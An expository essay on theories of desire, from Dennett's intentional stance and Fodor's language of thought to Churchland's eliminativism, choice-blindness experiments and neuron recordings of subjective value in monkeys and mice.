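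An interpreter using the intentional stance first attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, which are mostly relevant truths it has had a chance to learn. The interpreter then attributes the desires the system ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes will help it get these things. Finally, the interpreter predicts that the system will do what is reasonable given these beliefs and desires. For example, the interpreter would predict that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese. Attributing a strange or self-destructive desire requires a special explanation of how the creature came to have it.

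Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a true believer. He applies it to clams and even to thermostats. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain how interpretationists can exclude the simplest devices. They can say that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test because its design already explains everything it does.

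Dennett also suggests why desires can look more like stored sentences than they are. A restaurant customer who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy has expressed a very specific desire, and nobody could have attributed it to her if she hadn't spoken. But language often forces people to be more precise than their wants were beforehand. Dennett imagines a waiter asking a diner who has ordered baked beans how many he wants, which would make the diner specify a number he hadn't had in mind.

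### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that such descriptions can be objectively correct even if nothing inside the system resembles them. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of 90 dots. The same program produced every frame by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row. It added a different amount of random noise to each frame, so they range from crisp stripes to apparent chaos.

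Listing the colour of every dot in a frame takes 900 *bits*, or yes-or-no answers. One can also describe the stripes and then list the dots that don't fit them. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

If n is the proportion of wrong dots and they are scattered at random, an efficient code needs on average about 900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)] bits to record them. For the noise levels Dennett used, this gives:

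| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits needed to record them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing the stripes takes a few more bits, so at 50% noise the total is slightly longer than the full list. The frame then no longer contains the pattern, even though the same program produced the frame.

Dennett requires a system of description that could handle any frame, which rules out naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. There are 2 to the power of 900 possible frames, so naming all of them would require names of up to 900 bits.

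The criterion also applies to the device that looks up its choices between ten options in a table. Listing all 45 choices takes 45 bits, but specifying one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings takes only 22. The ranking is therefore a real pattern in the device's choices, although the device doesn't store it. If the engineer reverses a single entry, describing the choices as the ranking plus one exception takes about 28 bits, still fewer than 45.

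Dennett produced similar stripes a second way, without an instruction to draw them. He scattered black dots more densely around five positions across the frame. Then he repeatedly chose three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority, which produced fairly sharp edges. Someone looking closely can tell these frames from the first set, but "stripes with some noise" is a good short description of both. Dennett thinks human desires may be like the second set, with an orderly pattern emerging from many small processes that don't contain it.

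Two observers can also find different real patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the colour of each new dot. Jones assumes plain stripes and is wrong 33% of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but has to do much more calculation. With even bets of £1, Jones makes an average of 34p a bet and Brown makes 90p. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones makes more on average, £1.02 to Brown's 90p. Both make money, so both have found a real pattern.

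Dennett then imagines that Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his wrong prediction as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. The two interpretations might be equally accurate over many predictions, and Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them describes her real beliefs and desires.

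Davidson also accepts that more than one interpretation can be right, but he compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett's interpreters disagree about what Ella will do, so his view leaves much more unsettled.

### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists also define desire without reference to a particular inner structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Stalnaker similarly defines belief in terms of desire, so we again have to work out the two together.

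Interpretationists hold that an attribution of desire is correct because it belongs to the interpretation that makes the best sense of the agent as a whole, whereas dispositionalists hold that it is correct because the agent has the relevant tendencies, whether or not they form a rational pattern.

On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, believing something means having certain dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences, and someone with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline case. The account could be extended to desire. A man might say he wants to get fit and feel guilty when he misses a run, but have missed every run this year. On the extended account, he would partly want to get fit, and there might be nothing more to discover. An interpretationist would instead look for a set of beliefs and desires that made sense of him, such as a desire for fitness and a stronger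 one for comfort.

The two views also differ on whether feelings matter. Interpretationists rely on facts that an observer could in principle notice from outside, so on their view two people who would say and do the same things in every situation have the same desires. Schwitzgebel's approach allows their desires to differ if only one of them feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on his account a machine with no conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer.

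### A machine that answers from a table

Ned Block's look-up machine behaves just like a person, so its behaviour supports the same interpretation as the person's. Interpretationists therefore seem committed to saying it has the same desires.

Interpretationists could reply that such a machine is impossible. Two remarks of 20 words each, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, can be combined in 10¹²⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that fits inside a skull must therefore use a more compact method than a table of every possible exchange. This is a good reason to treat fluent conversation as evidence of something more organised than a table. But the objection to the definition still stands, because interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have a desire, and small tables that imitate a simple ranking are easy to build.

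Davidson, by contrast, holds that a typed conversation shows at most that a machine has mastered the grammar of a language. To know whether the machine means anything by its words, an interpreter must also see what in the world causes them. To mean anything, the machine must have a history of dealing with people and things. These requirements exclude a machine that has only exchanged text, but not a robot that has spent years among people and whose lookup table covers every sequence of camera images.

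Interpretationists can also add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe William Child's distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough, and *supplemented* interpretationism, which also requires certain background conditions. One such condition could be that the system does not work from a table. Adding it gives the verdict most people want, that the machine has no desires, but only by making internal structure matter. A pure interpretationist has to accept that the machine has desires, which is consistent but hard to believe.

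### A body controlled from elsewhere

Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body whose movements are controlled by radio from Mars. It walks, talks and eats lunch like anyone else, so an observer would naturally say it wants its lunch. But the desires behind its behaviour seem to belong to whoever is operating it.

Karl would still want his lunch if surgeons moved his brain to another building and connected it to his body by radio, so distance alone can't be the problem. An interpretationist can therefore say that the observer interpreted too small a system and should have included the controls on Mars. If Martians are operating the body, the best interpretation of everything they do might be that they want to fool us and that nobody wants the lunch.

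This reply works when the operators have aims of their own, because those aims will show up in the rest of their behaviour. But in Peacocke's version, the controller is a computer that has been given a vast list of what a typical human would do in each situation, so including it in the system just recreates the problem of Block's table. The reply also depends on knowing what controls the body, which an observer who saw only the body could not know. Lewis can respond better than a pure interpretationist, since his data already include such causal facts and he is willing to add constraints.

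### Whether desires are only a convenience

In 1971 Dennett described the decision to adopt the intentional stance as "pragmatic" and neither right nor wrong in itself. He added that it made no difference whether people used the word belief or some other word for what they attributed to a computer. A critic could object that this makes a desire only a handy way of talking, like an electrician's remark that lightning wants to find the best way to ground.

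Dennett's later work answers part of this complaint well. A pattern is there whether or not an observer chooses to look for it. Astrologers also describe patterns in people's lives, but Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, though some have by selling them. In *True Believers* he imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has no concept of desire. When an Earthling's simple predictions about people kept coming true, the Martian would find it miraculous. It would be missing something real about people.

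Dennett also compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points. He contrasts these with another abstract point, the centre of the smallest sphere that can be drawn around all the socks he has ever lost. He thinks a centre of gravity is real, and the sock point isn't, in the sense that only the centre of gravity is useful to science.

The answer is less successful where two good interpretations conflict. Dennett admits that in Ella's last moments the evidence would shift sharply towards Brown's interpretation, but he replies that using such evidence earlier would mean leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Someone who wants to know whether Ella is in danger has no reason to stay within the intentional stance, though, and if they could find out by looking more closely, it would be odd to call the choice between Jones and Brown a matter of taste. Dennett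 has shown that attributions of desire are objective where good interpreters agree, but they disagree in some of the cases that matter most.

### Whether a pattern can cause anything

People normally think that desires cause actions. If a desire is just a pattern in someone's actions, it seems unable to cause any of them. Beck made the same objection to the behavioural definition of preference.

Davidson was an interpretationist who insisted that reasons are causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he called the belief and desire that make sense of an action its *primary reason*. In his view, every mental event also has a physical description, even though no strict law connects the two kinds of description. The climber's wish to see the valley can cause her to set off because it is also a physical event. This explains how a desire can be a cause, but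 it doesn't show that the wish causes her to set off because it is a wish to see the valley, rather than because of its physical properties.

Dennett answers that point more directly with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more predictably than changing its colour or lettering, so the effect is best explained by what people believe. Anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind, he says, has found a causal power, which they can test by changing one thing at a time.

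The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, supports his view. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. One arrangement of five live cells, called a *glider*, returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. If another object is in its path, the two will collide unless the glider is removed in time. It seems reasonable to say that the glider caused the collision, though it is only a pattern in the cells.

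But a pattern can pass the compression test and still fail this one. Barometer readings help compress a record of the weather, but changing the reading doesn't change the weather. A ranking shortens the description of the look-up device's choices, but the device has no stored ranking to change. Dennett's reply therefore succeeds for patterns that someone could change with predictable results, but his criterion for a real pattern doesn't guarantee that a pattern can be changed in this way. The experiment with the sign changes what people believe about the restaurant. Testing whether their hunger also brings them in would require changing the hunger, for example by giving some of them lunch first.

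## Inner representations of desire and the denial that any exist, 1975 to 2018

Davidson and Dennett described what it is to want something without specifying anything inside the head. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought they had left out the most important part. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that desires are separate internal items, built much like sentences, that cause what people do. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that there may be no desires at all. Discoveries about the brain could in principle prove either Fodor or Churchland wrong.

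### Fodor's sentences in the head

On Fodor's theory, the brain contains symbols that combine into something like sentences, in a code that is not a spoken language. Someone who wants rain has an internal sentence meaning "it rains" in a role that leads her to try to bring rain about. Someone who believes it is raining has the same sentence in another role, which leads people to pick up umbrellas. Philosophers often picture these roles as a desire box and a belief box. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that in everyday speech people also sort mental states by attitude (wanting or believing) and by content (that it rains), so Fodor's theory, if true, would vindicate everyday psychology.

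Suppose Janet's desire box contains "I have a mango" and her belief box contains "if I go to the fridge, I have a mango". A simple mechanism could detect that the desire matches the end of the belief and put "I go to the fridge" in the desire box, which makes her walk there. The mechanism responds only to the shapes of the symbols, as a computer does, yet its results make sense given what the symbols mean. Davidson had no comparable account of how a desire could cause an action because of what it was a desire for.

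Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added in 1988 that inner sentences explain why people who can have one desire can also have closely related ones. Anyone who can want the dog to chase the cat can also want the cat to chase the dog. Building both desires from the same parts would explain this, whereas a list with a separate entry for each desire could easily contain one and not the other. Reusing parts also means that a thousand nouns and a hundred verbs are enough for 100 million desires of this form.

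Dennett objected by citing a chess program designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was true and would have helped an opponent, but the program contained no such explicit rule. Fodor replied that only the states that occur as steps in a mental process need their own sentences, and that the rest are dispositions. Egan thinks this reply is incomplete, because nobody had explained how a mere disposition comes to take part in reasoning when it is needed.

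The gap matters more for values than for passing wants. A neighbour who keeps choosing jobs with shorter hours may never have had a sentence about free time in her head, and her value may be more like the program's habit with its queen. Realists can allow for this. Klempner (1997) argues in *A Defense of Intentional Realism* that people have attitudes such as desire and that these cause behaviour, and neither claim requires the attitudes to be sentences.

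### Schroeder ties desire to reward

Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) looks for desire in a particular brain system. People tend to pursue what they want, to enjoy getting it, and to find it rewarding. According to a review in Metapsychology, philosophers had usually based their theories on motivation or pleasure. Schroeder thinks motivation and pleasure are normal effects of desire, and that desire itself consists in reward.

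Schroeder takes his idea of reward from *reinforcement learning*, the theory of how a system learns from signals that make it more likely to repeat what it has just done. In the brain, cells that release dopamine carry such a signal. On his theory, to want something for its own sake is to be set up so that representing it as true helps to produce the signal. For example, a father wants his daughter to pass her exams if the thought that she has passed helps to produce the signal in his brain. He can want this even if he can do nothing to help her, and even on a day when he is too depressed to enjoy anything.

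This handles a case that is awkward for theories based on motivation. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who care deeply about the weather but cannot act. They seem to have desires but no tendency to act on them.

A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a weak step in Schroeder's argument. Schroeder reasons that reinforcement learning reveals what reward is, that being rewarded is being given something one desires, and that reinforcement learning therefore reveals what desire is. The review objects that "reward" may not mean the same thing in both premises. An employee has normally earned or worked for her bonus, and it changes how she works because she expects another, whereas a burst of dopamine can change behaviour without any such expectation. This objection blocks the inference, but the reward system might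 still turn out to be where desires are.

Alternatively, the brain may use the signal to learn about values without the signal itself being a value. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that causally regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and treats reward signals as information about that quantity. On this view, Schroeder would have found how people learn what they want, but not the desires themselves. Recordings from single neurons are more direct evidence on that question than arguments about the word "reward".

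### Churchland's case against desire

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, starts from the claim that everyday talk about the mind is a theory, which philosophers call *folk psychology*. The theory has laws, though people rarely state them. One is that anyone who fears that something will happen wants it not to happen. Another is that anyone who wants something, believes that some action would bring it about, and is able to take that action will take it, unless they have conflicting desires or a better plan. Churchland compares these laws with the physical law that a body of mass *m* under a force *f* accelerates at *f/m*, except that the folk laws relate propositions rather than numbers.

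Churchland thinks this theory is probably false, for three reasons. First, it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creativity, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It also can't explain how infants and animals learn, because it describes learning as storing beliefs, and the ability to store beliefs must itself be learned. Second, it has made little progress. People no longer use it to explain the wind by its anger or the sea by its fury, and they are not noticeably better than Sophocles was at using it to explain one another. Third, it has no visible connection to physics, chemistry and biology, which fit together into a single account of human beings.

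Churchland concludes only that elimination is a serious possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, critics reply that an incomplete theory need not be false and that folk psychology has inspired productive research. The charge that folk psychology has stagnated is particularly weak for desire. Sophocles had the folk law that people do what they think will get them what they want, but he couldn't have calculated that a climber will choose K1 once her chance of a view passes 50%. Frank Ramsey and his successors got that result by putting numbers on the beliefs and desires in that law.

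The lack of connection to neuroscience is more serious, but it can mean several things. Eric Saidel argues in *What Price Neurophilosophy?* that classical genetics doesn't reduce to molecular genetics either, and nobody takes this as a reason to eliminate classical genetics.

Functionalists answer more generally that "desire" names a role that many kinds of machinery could play, so no theory of neurons could replace it. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have made the same defence. Alchemists attributed the shine of metals, and their tendency to melt, to a spirit called mercury. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could have said that "being ensouled by mercury" was a functional state, defined by shining, melting when heated and combining with similar substances. This defence would have saved a terrible theory, and it could save any other.

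The story shows that defining a role doesn't guarantee that anything plays it. It also suggests a way to tell whether something does, which is to see whether a single state controls all the effects in the role. No single state of a substance controls both shine and ease of melting, since mica shines but is hard to melt, and wax melts easily but doesn't shine. Hunger is a better candidate, because giving someone lunch changes what she will buy, how far she will walk for food and how much she enjoys eating it, all at once.

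Desire might also exist without being a useful scientific category. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes things that don't exist, such as demons, from things like weeds, which exist but form no useful category for botanists. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has argued that "emotion" is like "weed", because it covers several unrelated kinds of state. If motivation, pleasure and reward are separate in the brain, the same may be true of "desire". Scientists would then have good reason to use three words, but it would still be true that people want things.

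### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network

Churchland had no detailed example of a mind without beliefs and desires. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to supply one, using an artificial neural network. They argue only that if human memory works like their network, then beliefs don't exist. They think the argument extends straightforwardly to desires.

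They accept that a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's account of the planets but still held that there were planets. By contrast, chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance supposedly released in burning, didn't exist, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. The authors admit that it takes judgement to decide how much resemblance is enough.

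In their view, folk psychology attributes three properties to beliefs and desires. They are *functionally discrete*, which means that someone can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They are *semantically interpretable*, which means that they have a meaning, and people generalise about them by that meaning, as when we predict what anyone who believes the train is late will do. And each can *play a causal role* of its own. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about whether she went because of the e-mail, the assistant or both. She might have gone only to talk to her assistant, even though the e-mail would have been enough to take her there if the assistant had been away.

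The network has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input is a string of ones and zeros in which the first eight digits stand for an animal and the last eight for a feature, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, sums the results and adds a number called a *bias*. The output unit does the same with the results from the hidden units. The network has 73 adjustable numbers in total, made up of 68 connection strengths and five biases.

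Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with *backpropagation*, a standard procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to all the network's numbers to reduce the error in its output. They used 16 sentences, ten true ones such as "fish have gills" and six false ones such as "cats have fins". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which it had not been trained on.

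No single part of this network stores "dogs have fur". Each answer depends on many of the network's numbers, most of which also help with many other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network the same way on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its numbers differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. They also note that both networks, and countless others, store the information that dogs have fur, but have nothing else in common that a network theorist could describe. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence rather than another caused a particular answer and, since folk psychology requires such questions to make sense, that nothing in the network is a belief.

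The conclusion applies only to networks that researchers propose as models of thinking itself. If a network merely shows how neurons carry out a more orderly process, beliefs and desires could belong to that process.

### Whether scattered storage rules out separate desires

The authors considered whether the network might store its sentences separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who knows the system can still delete just that sentence. The authors conceded that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

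Their own extra sentence, "fish have eggs", is a poor example. Training spread the difference across the network, but storing the sentence didn't require that. The code for "eggs" switches on two input units that are off in all 16 of the other sentences, so the connections from those units don't affect the original answers. An engineer could take the first network and reset the four connections from one of these units until "fish have eggs" gave every hidden unit the same total as "fish have fins". The output would then be the same too, so the network would classify the new sentence as true. This would change only four of the network's 73 numbers and leave all 16 original answers exactly as they were. It would also affect the network's output for "dogs have eggs", so the change isn't perfectly isolated, but Henry couldn't forget where the keys are without losing some related beliefs either.

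Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, dispute Ramsey and colleagues' assumption that when the connections encoding one item are active, everything else encoded in those connections is active too. They built a network as a counterexample, which Egan describes as one in which a single distributed representation can come or go by itself.

Two connections are enough to see how this is possible. Suppose they have strengths *v* and *w* and feed a unit that drives Alice towards her office. Thinking of e-mail sends signals of 1 and 1 along them, and thinking of her assistant sends 1 and −1. Multiplying each signal by its connection's strength and adding the results gives

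pull of e-mail = v + w
pull of assistant = v − w

With v = 2 and w = 1, e-mail has a pull of 3 and the assistant a pull of 1. Changing v to 3 and w to 2 raises the pull of e-mail to 5 and leaves the assistant's at 1. Both connections had to change because each contributes to both desires. Even so, the desire to send e-mail is a definite quantity that an engineer can alter without altering the other desire. When Alice thinks only of e-mail, the strength of her other desire doesn't affect what she does, even though every connection is in use.

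One could reply that a desire isn't really scattered if a simple sum can pick it out. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "scattered". A sum of two connection strengths can be a real cause, just as a temperature can. But two connections can hold only two independent quantities, so with a third desire, changing one would disturb another. Researchers have to find out whether a large network or a brain keeps its desires separate enough to avoid this, and later work on language models has looked for quantities of this sort.

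Egan points out that a network's representation of a proposition could have effects even if no separate part of the network represents it. Ruling this out requires the premise that only separate parts can have effects, which Ramsey and colleagues never argue for. Egan also holds that folk psychology describes inner causes but makes no claim about how the brain realises them. The way the network stores information therefore doesn't imply that beliefs and desires don't exist. That would follow if nobody could change one belief or desire without changing the others unpredictably, but a list of 73 numbers that looks disorganised is weak evidence of that.

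Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, rejects the first premise instead. He thinks folk psychology is a craft that people practise with great skill, and that the "theory" is an ideology about the craft, which can easily be wrong. The University of Hong Kong's lecture notes *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism* compare people who use folk psychology to a pilot who flies well despite having a mistaken idea of what keeps aeroplanes up.

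Dennett's reply defends the practice well but helps a realist less, since good predictions don't show what causes the behaviour. He also distinguishes *beliefs* from *opinions*. John believes that sheep don't dissolve in water, although he has never considered it. When someone asks him whether sheep are mammals and he says yes, he forms an opinion, which is explicit and has the structure of a sentence. Wants may divide in a similar way. If someone asks the neighbour what matters to her and she says "my free time", she is expressing an opinion about her values, which could differ from whatever has been guiding her choice of jobs.

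### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that even simple questions about preference can get contradictory answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known example in 1971, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average gain |
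|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | lose $2 | $3.94 |

Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 participants, 127 (73%) gave the long shot the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

No single ranking can explain this. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and wants $6 for the long shot. Her prices imply that the safe bet is worth $3.50 to her and the long shot $6. Since she ranks the safe bet above the long shot, she would have to prefer $3.50 to $6.

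Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that it came from careless methods or low stakes, but they found it too. Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, and that how the person asks affects the preference they construct.

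Constructed answers can still be based on something stable. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two-thirds of the reversals to people setting too high a price on the long shot, and only about a tenth to circular preferences. Naming a price in dollars seems to make people concentrate on the dollars they could win. Someone with a steady liking for money and a steady dislike of risk could therefore reverse her preferences, because choosing a bet and pricing it lead her to weigh the two differently. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals became less common when people repeated the task in a market.

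Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec separated the stable and unstable parts of people's valuations in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered far more than students with low ones, yet more than 95% of the students offered more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Later experiments have found that arbitrary numbers affect prices much less, which makes the stable part seem larger than it did in the original study.

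### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 and secretly swapped people's choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, an experimenter showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, he handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On three of the trials, he used sleight of hand and a hidden second card to give them the photograph they had rejected.

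Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even counting those who later said they had suspected something, the researchers put the detection rate at no more than 26%. People's reasons for choices they hadn't made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for choices they had made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

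In 2010 the same group found that people also miss swaps between jams and between teas, which may matter more to them than strangers' faces do. At a supermarket tasting stall, 180 shoppers chose one of two products in each category, then tried what they thought was their choice again. The jars had a hidden second compartment that held the other option. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and only about half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

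The effect also occurs with opinions that people care about more. In 2012 the researchers used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of some of the moral statements that participants had just rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

These experiments are strong evidence that people can invent explanations for their choices, but weaker evidence that the choices had no stable cause. Someone who doesn't notice that the face she picked was swapped for another has lost track of which one she picked, but the first face's symmetry may still have caused her choice, and could lead her to make the same choice again.

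### Chater's flat mind

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, desires and values that their words and actions express. He thinks the brain improvises them as needed, so quickly and fluently that people believe they already had them.

Chater begins with Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Readers can argue about whether she really wanted to die, but there is no fact about it beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that if a real Anna had survived and someone had asked her, her answer would also be an interpretation made up after the event, with no more authority than a reader's. A fictionalist about values could say much the same, though Chater reaches the view through experiments such as those on choice blindness.

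Chater has to explain why people are as predictable as they are if they improvise their thoughts and choices. A vegetarian's tastes, for example, don't change from one restaurant to the next. Chater answers that people improvise from precedent. In his account, every thought and choice leaves a trace in memory, and the brain builds the next one from traces of similar occasions. People therefore develop settled habits of mind, much as a jazz musician develops a style.

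But Chater concedes a good deal to the realist with this answer. The traces are inside the person, they last, and they shape many later choices. He does deny that they have the form of a stored list of desires, like the sentences in Fodor's desire box or the ten numbers in the device that ranks its options.

Researchers have also altered these traces experimentally. In 2014 Johansson, Hall and colleagues, including Chater, swapped photographs as before and then showed people the same pairs again. Participants were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenters had led them to think they had chosen it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who had accepted false versions of their answers to a political survey shifted their attitudes towards those false answers, and that the shift was still present a week later. On Chater's account, the trick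 works because it gives participants a false precedent, which they then follow as if it were their own.

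## The search for value signals in the brain, 1999 to 2025

Sleight-of-hand experiments can show that people lose track of what they chose, but they can't show what caused the choice. In the late 1990s, neuroscientists began recording from single neurons while animals chose between rewards, and the new field became known as neuroeconomics. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, a later critique by Hayden and Niv, dates the field's start to a 1999 study by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher.

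Platt and Glimcher's monkeys earned juice by looking towards one of two lights. The experimenters varied how much juice each eye movement could earn and how likely it was to earn any. Neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, fired more before a movement from which the monkey could expect more juice. These neurons might have been signalling value, or they might have been preparing eye movements and firing more when the animal was keener to make one. To separate these possibilities, researchers needed neurons that tracked how good an option was, whatever movement was needed to get it.

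### Monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, track subjective value. According to WashU Medicine, the medical school where Padoa-Schioppa works, this was the first concrete evidence that the brain calculates subjective values, as Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham had suggested in the 18th century.

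On each trial, a monkey chose between two juices, A and B, offered in varying amounts. It preferred A when offered one drop of each, but would choose B if offered enough of it. If it was equally likely to choose one drop of A or three drops of B, then a drop of A was worth three drops of B to that monkey. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad inferred these relative values from the choices, much as an economist would, and then looked for neurons whose firing varied with them.

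Animals are not perfectly consistent, so researchers fit a curve to the choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, adapted the task for mice and used a curve equivalent to

P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + (ρq_A / q_B)^η)

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, ρ is the number of drops of B that are worth one drop of A, and η measures how consistent the animal is. In one session a mouse chose between sugar water (A) and plain water (B) with ρ = 2.2 and η = 2.1. When the alternative is one drop of sugar water, the formula gives the mouse a 16% chance of choosing one drop of plain water, 45% for two drops, 78% for four and 89% for six. If η were half as large, the chances for one drop and six drops would be 30% and 74%. The mouse would choose more erratically, although a drop of sugar water would still be worth 2.2 drops of plain water to it.

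Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three classes of neuron in the monkeys. Suppose a drop of A is worth two drops of B. The table shows what each class would track on two trials, with values in drops of B.

| Class of neuron | One drop of A or three of B; monkey takes B | Two drops of A or three of B; monkey takes A |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value, juice A | 2 | 4 |
| Offer value, juice B | 3 | 3 |
| Chosen value | 3 | 4 |
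| Chosen juice | B | A |

The firing did not depend on which side of the screen a juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* later reported recordings from 786 neurons in two monkeys choosing between options that also differed in the effort needed to obtain them. The location of an offer again typically made no difference. Some neurons tracked the value of a particular juice, and others tracked the value of the option that took more effort or the one that took less.

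The offer value cells look like *evaluative representations*, internal states that encode how good an option is for the agent rather than what the option is like. They do not seem to respond only to a particular taste, since WashU Medicine reports that a neuron that tracked the value of grape juice would track the value of kiwi punch when the monkey was choosing between kiwi punch and peach juice. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes a test in which monkeys chose between bundles of two juices. Single neurons responded similarly to bundles the monkey liked equally, even when the amounts of juice differed, and more strongly to a preferred bundle, even if it contained less of one juice.

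Offer value cells carry the information a decision needs as input, and chosen juice cells correspond to its outcome. Computer models built from the three classes of cell can choose between two options, but they show only that the brain could choose this way. The recordings alone cannot rule out that offer value cells track value without affecting choices, just as the device with a look-up table could contain ten totals that matched its ranking perfectly but had no effect on its choices.

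### Stimulating the value cells

Ruling that out requires changing the cells' activity. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes experiments that the same group had published in 2020. A monkey saw two offers in sequence, and during one of them the experimenters passed a current of 25, 50 or 125 microamps through an electrode in its orbitofrontal cortex. The current biased the monkeys' choices, sometimes towards the first or the second offer, and sometimes towards a particular juice, depending on the range of values offered.

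The link with range makes sense because, according to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, offer value cells adjust to the range of values available. When the range is twice as wide, each extra unit of value adds half as much firing. Suppose offers of A are worth between 0 and 4, offers of B are worth between 0 and 10, and the cells for each juice fire 20 extra spikes a second at the top of its range. A current that adds two spikes a second to all of these cells would make A seem better by 0.4 and B by 1, and so push the monkey towards B. An electrode can't easily excite the cells for one juice alone, because the two groups lie next to each other, but exciting both can still bias choices in a predictable direction.

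Realists would hope for this kind of result, because changing the cells' activity shifted choices in the direction you would expect from what the cells seem to encode. But the electrode also excited neurons that weren't offer value cells, and the experimenters inferred which neurons mattered from the pattern of the biases.

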